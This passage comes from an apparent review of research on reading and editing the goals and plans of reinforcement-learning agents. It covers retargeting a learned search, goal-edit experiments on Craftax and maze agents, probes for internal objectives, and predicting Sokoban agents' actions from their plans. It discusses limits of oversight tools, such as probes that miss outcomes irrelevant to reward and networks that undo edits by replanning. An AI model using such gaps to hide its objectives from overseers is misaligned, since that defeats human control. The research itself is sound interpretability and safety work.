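where g is the number of steps taken to reach the square and h is an estimate of the steps remaining. To get h in a maze, the program can pretend that the walls are gone and measure the straight-line distance to the target. This works for any target, so a new target automatically produces a new heuristic. But suppose training had instead produced an h that favours the top right, because the cheese was always there. After an edit to the target, the search would still explore the top right first, and with little time to compute it might never find the new target.

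Shah expected a network that had only ever had one goal to use heuristics of the second kind, since they would be more efficient. Wentworth imagined a search that calls itself on subproblems. To plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first look for a route to San Francisco. Each subproblem is a new target, so training would favor a general search, and engineers would change only the target of the outermost call. Shah found this architecture plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but still expected real systems to rely less on search and be more closely tuned to their training.

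Another commenter argued that the chess engine Stockfish could direct its search toward having as many pawns as possible instead of winning, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. A retargeted AI might therefore lose to rivals that kept their specialized heuristics. Someone replied that engineers with such good tools could probably retarget all the relevant systems, so efficiency would matter less. Wentworth replied that highly specialized systems would not be the general ones that pose most of the danger. That answers the objection only if a model's generality comes from a general search rather than a large collection of specialized skills, which is the point in dispute.

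Shah also objected that retargeting is useless without very good interpretability tools, while other safety methods can use weak ones. For example, an AI in a debate might point to a few of its opponent's activations as evidence that the opponent is thinking about making pathogens. This objection has become stronger since 2022. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to methods it can test on today's models. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a less demanding use of a located target, which is to read it during training and start again with a different setup if it is wrong.

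### Two attempts on small agents

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) trained a small network to pick up a purple key in one phase and a blue key in the next, alternating repeatedly. After some early training, the agent regained a high reward within each phase, even though a single phase was too short to learn the task from scratch. The post interprets this as a sign of a modular goal representation, although fast relearning would also occur if the two behaviours shared navigation skills and differed by small changes spread throughout the network. The aim was to edit the goal representation so that the agent would collect a colour it had never been trained to seek, but the post ends before any attempt to locate the representation.

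*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) trained a transformer with about five million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which an agent earns rewards for many achievements. Probes on the transformer's activations could predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. Probes on the raw observation did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next task obvious. Steering with the activation probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

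The author then trained copies of the agent further on narrow rewards, such as one given only for killing cows or only for making torches, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights were enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. When the author transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

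This changes the agent's goal through a small part of the network, but it isn't retargeting in Wentworth's sense. Each goal needed its own training run to find the right weights, so there was no common slot where the author could write a new one. The author interprets the weights as strengthening "goal-conditioned reflexes" rather than redirecting long-term planning. The agent had also learned most of these tasks before, as steps towards its usual rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that it could pursue an unfamiliar goal.

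### Reading an agent's objective

Reading an agent's objective is easier than replacing it. In April 2023, Paul Colognese explored whether overseers could solve the alignment problem by detecting and evaluating all of an AI system's objectives during training and deployment. *High-level interpretability* (2023) develops this idea and defines an internal objective as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to a target outcome. That mechanism may be a search or a set of heuristics, so the proposal doesn't depend on finding search in the agent.

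The post tests a simple version on maze-solvers from the same family as the one Mini and colleagues studied. An agent has to represent where its target is, so the target's location should be easier to read from its middle and later layers than the location of an object it ignores. In mazes with cheese and a red gem, probes on a cheese-seeking network located the cheese well, but they located the gem about as poorly as probes on an untrained network did. An overseer who didn't know which object the agent sought could have correctly guessed the cheese from these results.

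The overseer would first need to consider cheese as a possible goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the general task as probing for unspecified objectives, which is much harder than choosing from a short list. *High-level interpretability* acknowledges two further problems. The probes can't distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both must track the cheese's location. They also failed to detect the goal of reaching the top-right corner, because every network tracked that location. The method would also be misleading for the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied, because its network has channels that mark the cheese even when the mouse is heading for the corner.

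A follow-up post, *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* (2024), suggests training probes to predict the outcomes an agent produces, then examining them for a compact representation of the objective. Such probes could at least distinguish seeking from avoiding if the training data included both.

### Does an explicit plan make an agent easier to predict?

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much an observer gains from an agent's internals. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban:

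| Agent | How it plans | Internal information given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Runs a hand-written tree search in a learned model of the game | The line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Learns how to use a learned model of the game | All the lines it simulated |
| DRC | Has no separate planner, but behaves as if it plans | Hidden states at every tick |
| IMPALA | Shows no sign of planning | The last convolutional layer |

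For each agent, they trained a neural network to estimate

$P(A_{t+1}, \ldots, A_{t+5} \mid S_t, A_t, I_t)$

where S is the current board, A is an action and I is the extra information. A prediction counted as correct only if all five future actions were right. The baseline predictor received the board and current action but no extra information.

With 50,000 training examples, access to the plan raised accuracy for MuZero from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, per-action accuracy would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker showed a similar gain. Accuracy improved only moderately for DRC and IMPALA, so an explicit plan was much more useful than raw activations.

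The comparison measures how easily a predictor can use the information, as well as how much there is. The predictor receives MuZero's plan as a sequence of boards and moves, but has to learn how the DRC encodes its plan. Chung and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may contain plans, or may just describe the board more conveniently. IMPALA's improvement favours the second explanation for at least part of the gain. For the DRC, later work by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues also supports the first. A predictor given the locations of the channels that hold the plan might do better, but Chung and colleagues did not test one.

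Another task was to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. The explicit planners' plans helped with this, but the internals of DRC and IMPALA did not help at all. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so these agents probably didn't represent it. Someone who inspects only what an agent represents can therefore miss consequences that matter to people but don't affect the agent's reward.

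For the second method, simulation, Chung and colleagues trained a model of the game alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. When the model was accurate, the simulations predicted both actions and events better than the explicit planners' own plans did. Simulation requires no knowledge of how the agent works, so an inspector with a good simulator may have little reason to read the agent's plan.

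Good simulators are often unavailable, so the team made the models worse in three ways: they shrank them, randomly cancelled a quarter of the agent's actions, or displayed the agent up to one square from its true position. Accuracy in predicting actions generally fell less with explicit plans than with simulation. A planner can choose well with an imperfect model, while an agent running inside a bad simulation sees boards unlike any from its training. Neither method was consistently better for the blue square. These tests compared plans from two agents with simulations of two others, so some of the difference may come from the agents. All the results come from one game.

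### Later tests over longer periods

An inspector also has to know what form the plan takes. Bush and colleagues report in an appendix that probes trained to predict their Sokoban agent's actions one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline. The agent stores routes by square, not as a timed list of actions. When it has stored several routes, an observer may be unable to tell which one it will follow first.

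In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) predicted an agent's position much further ahead. The agent had to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96×96 world, seeing only a small area at a time. A linear decoder could use the agent's recurrent state to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline based on average movement. This worked only when the team also trained the agent to output its current position; otherwise, decoding fell to chance. Designers can apparently make an agent easier to decode, but an agent that tracks its position and moves in regular patterns may be predictable without storing a plan.

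The most recent test suggests that an agent's internal activity may predict the general course of events better than specific ones. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that early internal activity predicted whether agents would later succeed, but was worse at predicting particular events such as the next meal or injury. The paper interprets this to mean that the agents represent broad situations, such as approaching food or running low on energy, rather than exact futures. It may therefore be more realistic to warn that an agent is heading for trouble than to forecast its moves.

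### What reading and redirecting require

To predict an agent from its plan, an inspector needs a plan that is complete and current. MuZero's plan comes close over five steps, but MuZero searches again after every move and may choose a different plan. The Sokoban network's path channels cover a much longer period, but they leave out the exact order of the moves, and a route may be unfinished when the agent sets off. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, an inspector would find a line that the network doesn't play. In the maze-solver, an inspector would find a possible destination but no route.

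Editing a goal or plan redirects an agent only if the rest of the network follows the edit. In the maze-solver, editing a single activation works mainly near the mouse's usual route. Edits to the Sokoban network's path channels reliably change the next move, but the network can undo them by replanning, an ability that is useful in a planner but makes it harder to control. For Leela, nobody has shown that changing the future move represented in the network makes it choose a matching first move.

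Someone who edits an agent's plan has to know a good route and supply another for the next level. Someone who edits its goal can leave the planning to the network, but only if its planning machinery can work with the new goal. The Sokoban network can build routes to targets in new places, but the rule that boxes belong on targets is built into its weights, and *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* judges that the game itself makes retargeting infeasible. The Craftax agent's author, by contrast, could change what it pursued without finding a readable goal in its activations, so being able to redirect an agent doesn't guarantee that anyone can inspect its intentions.
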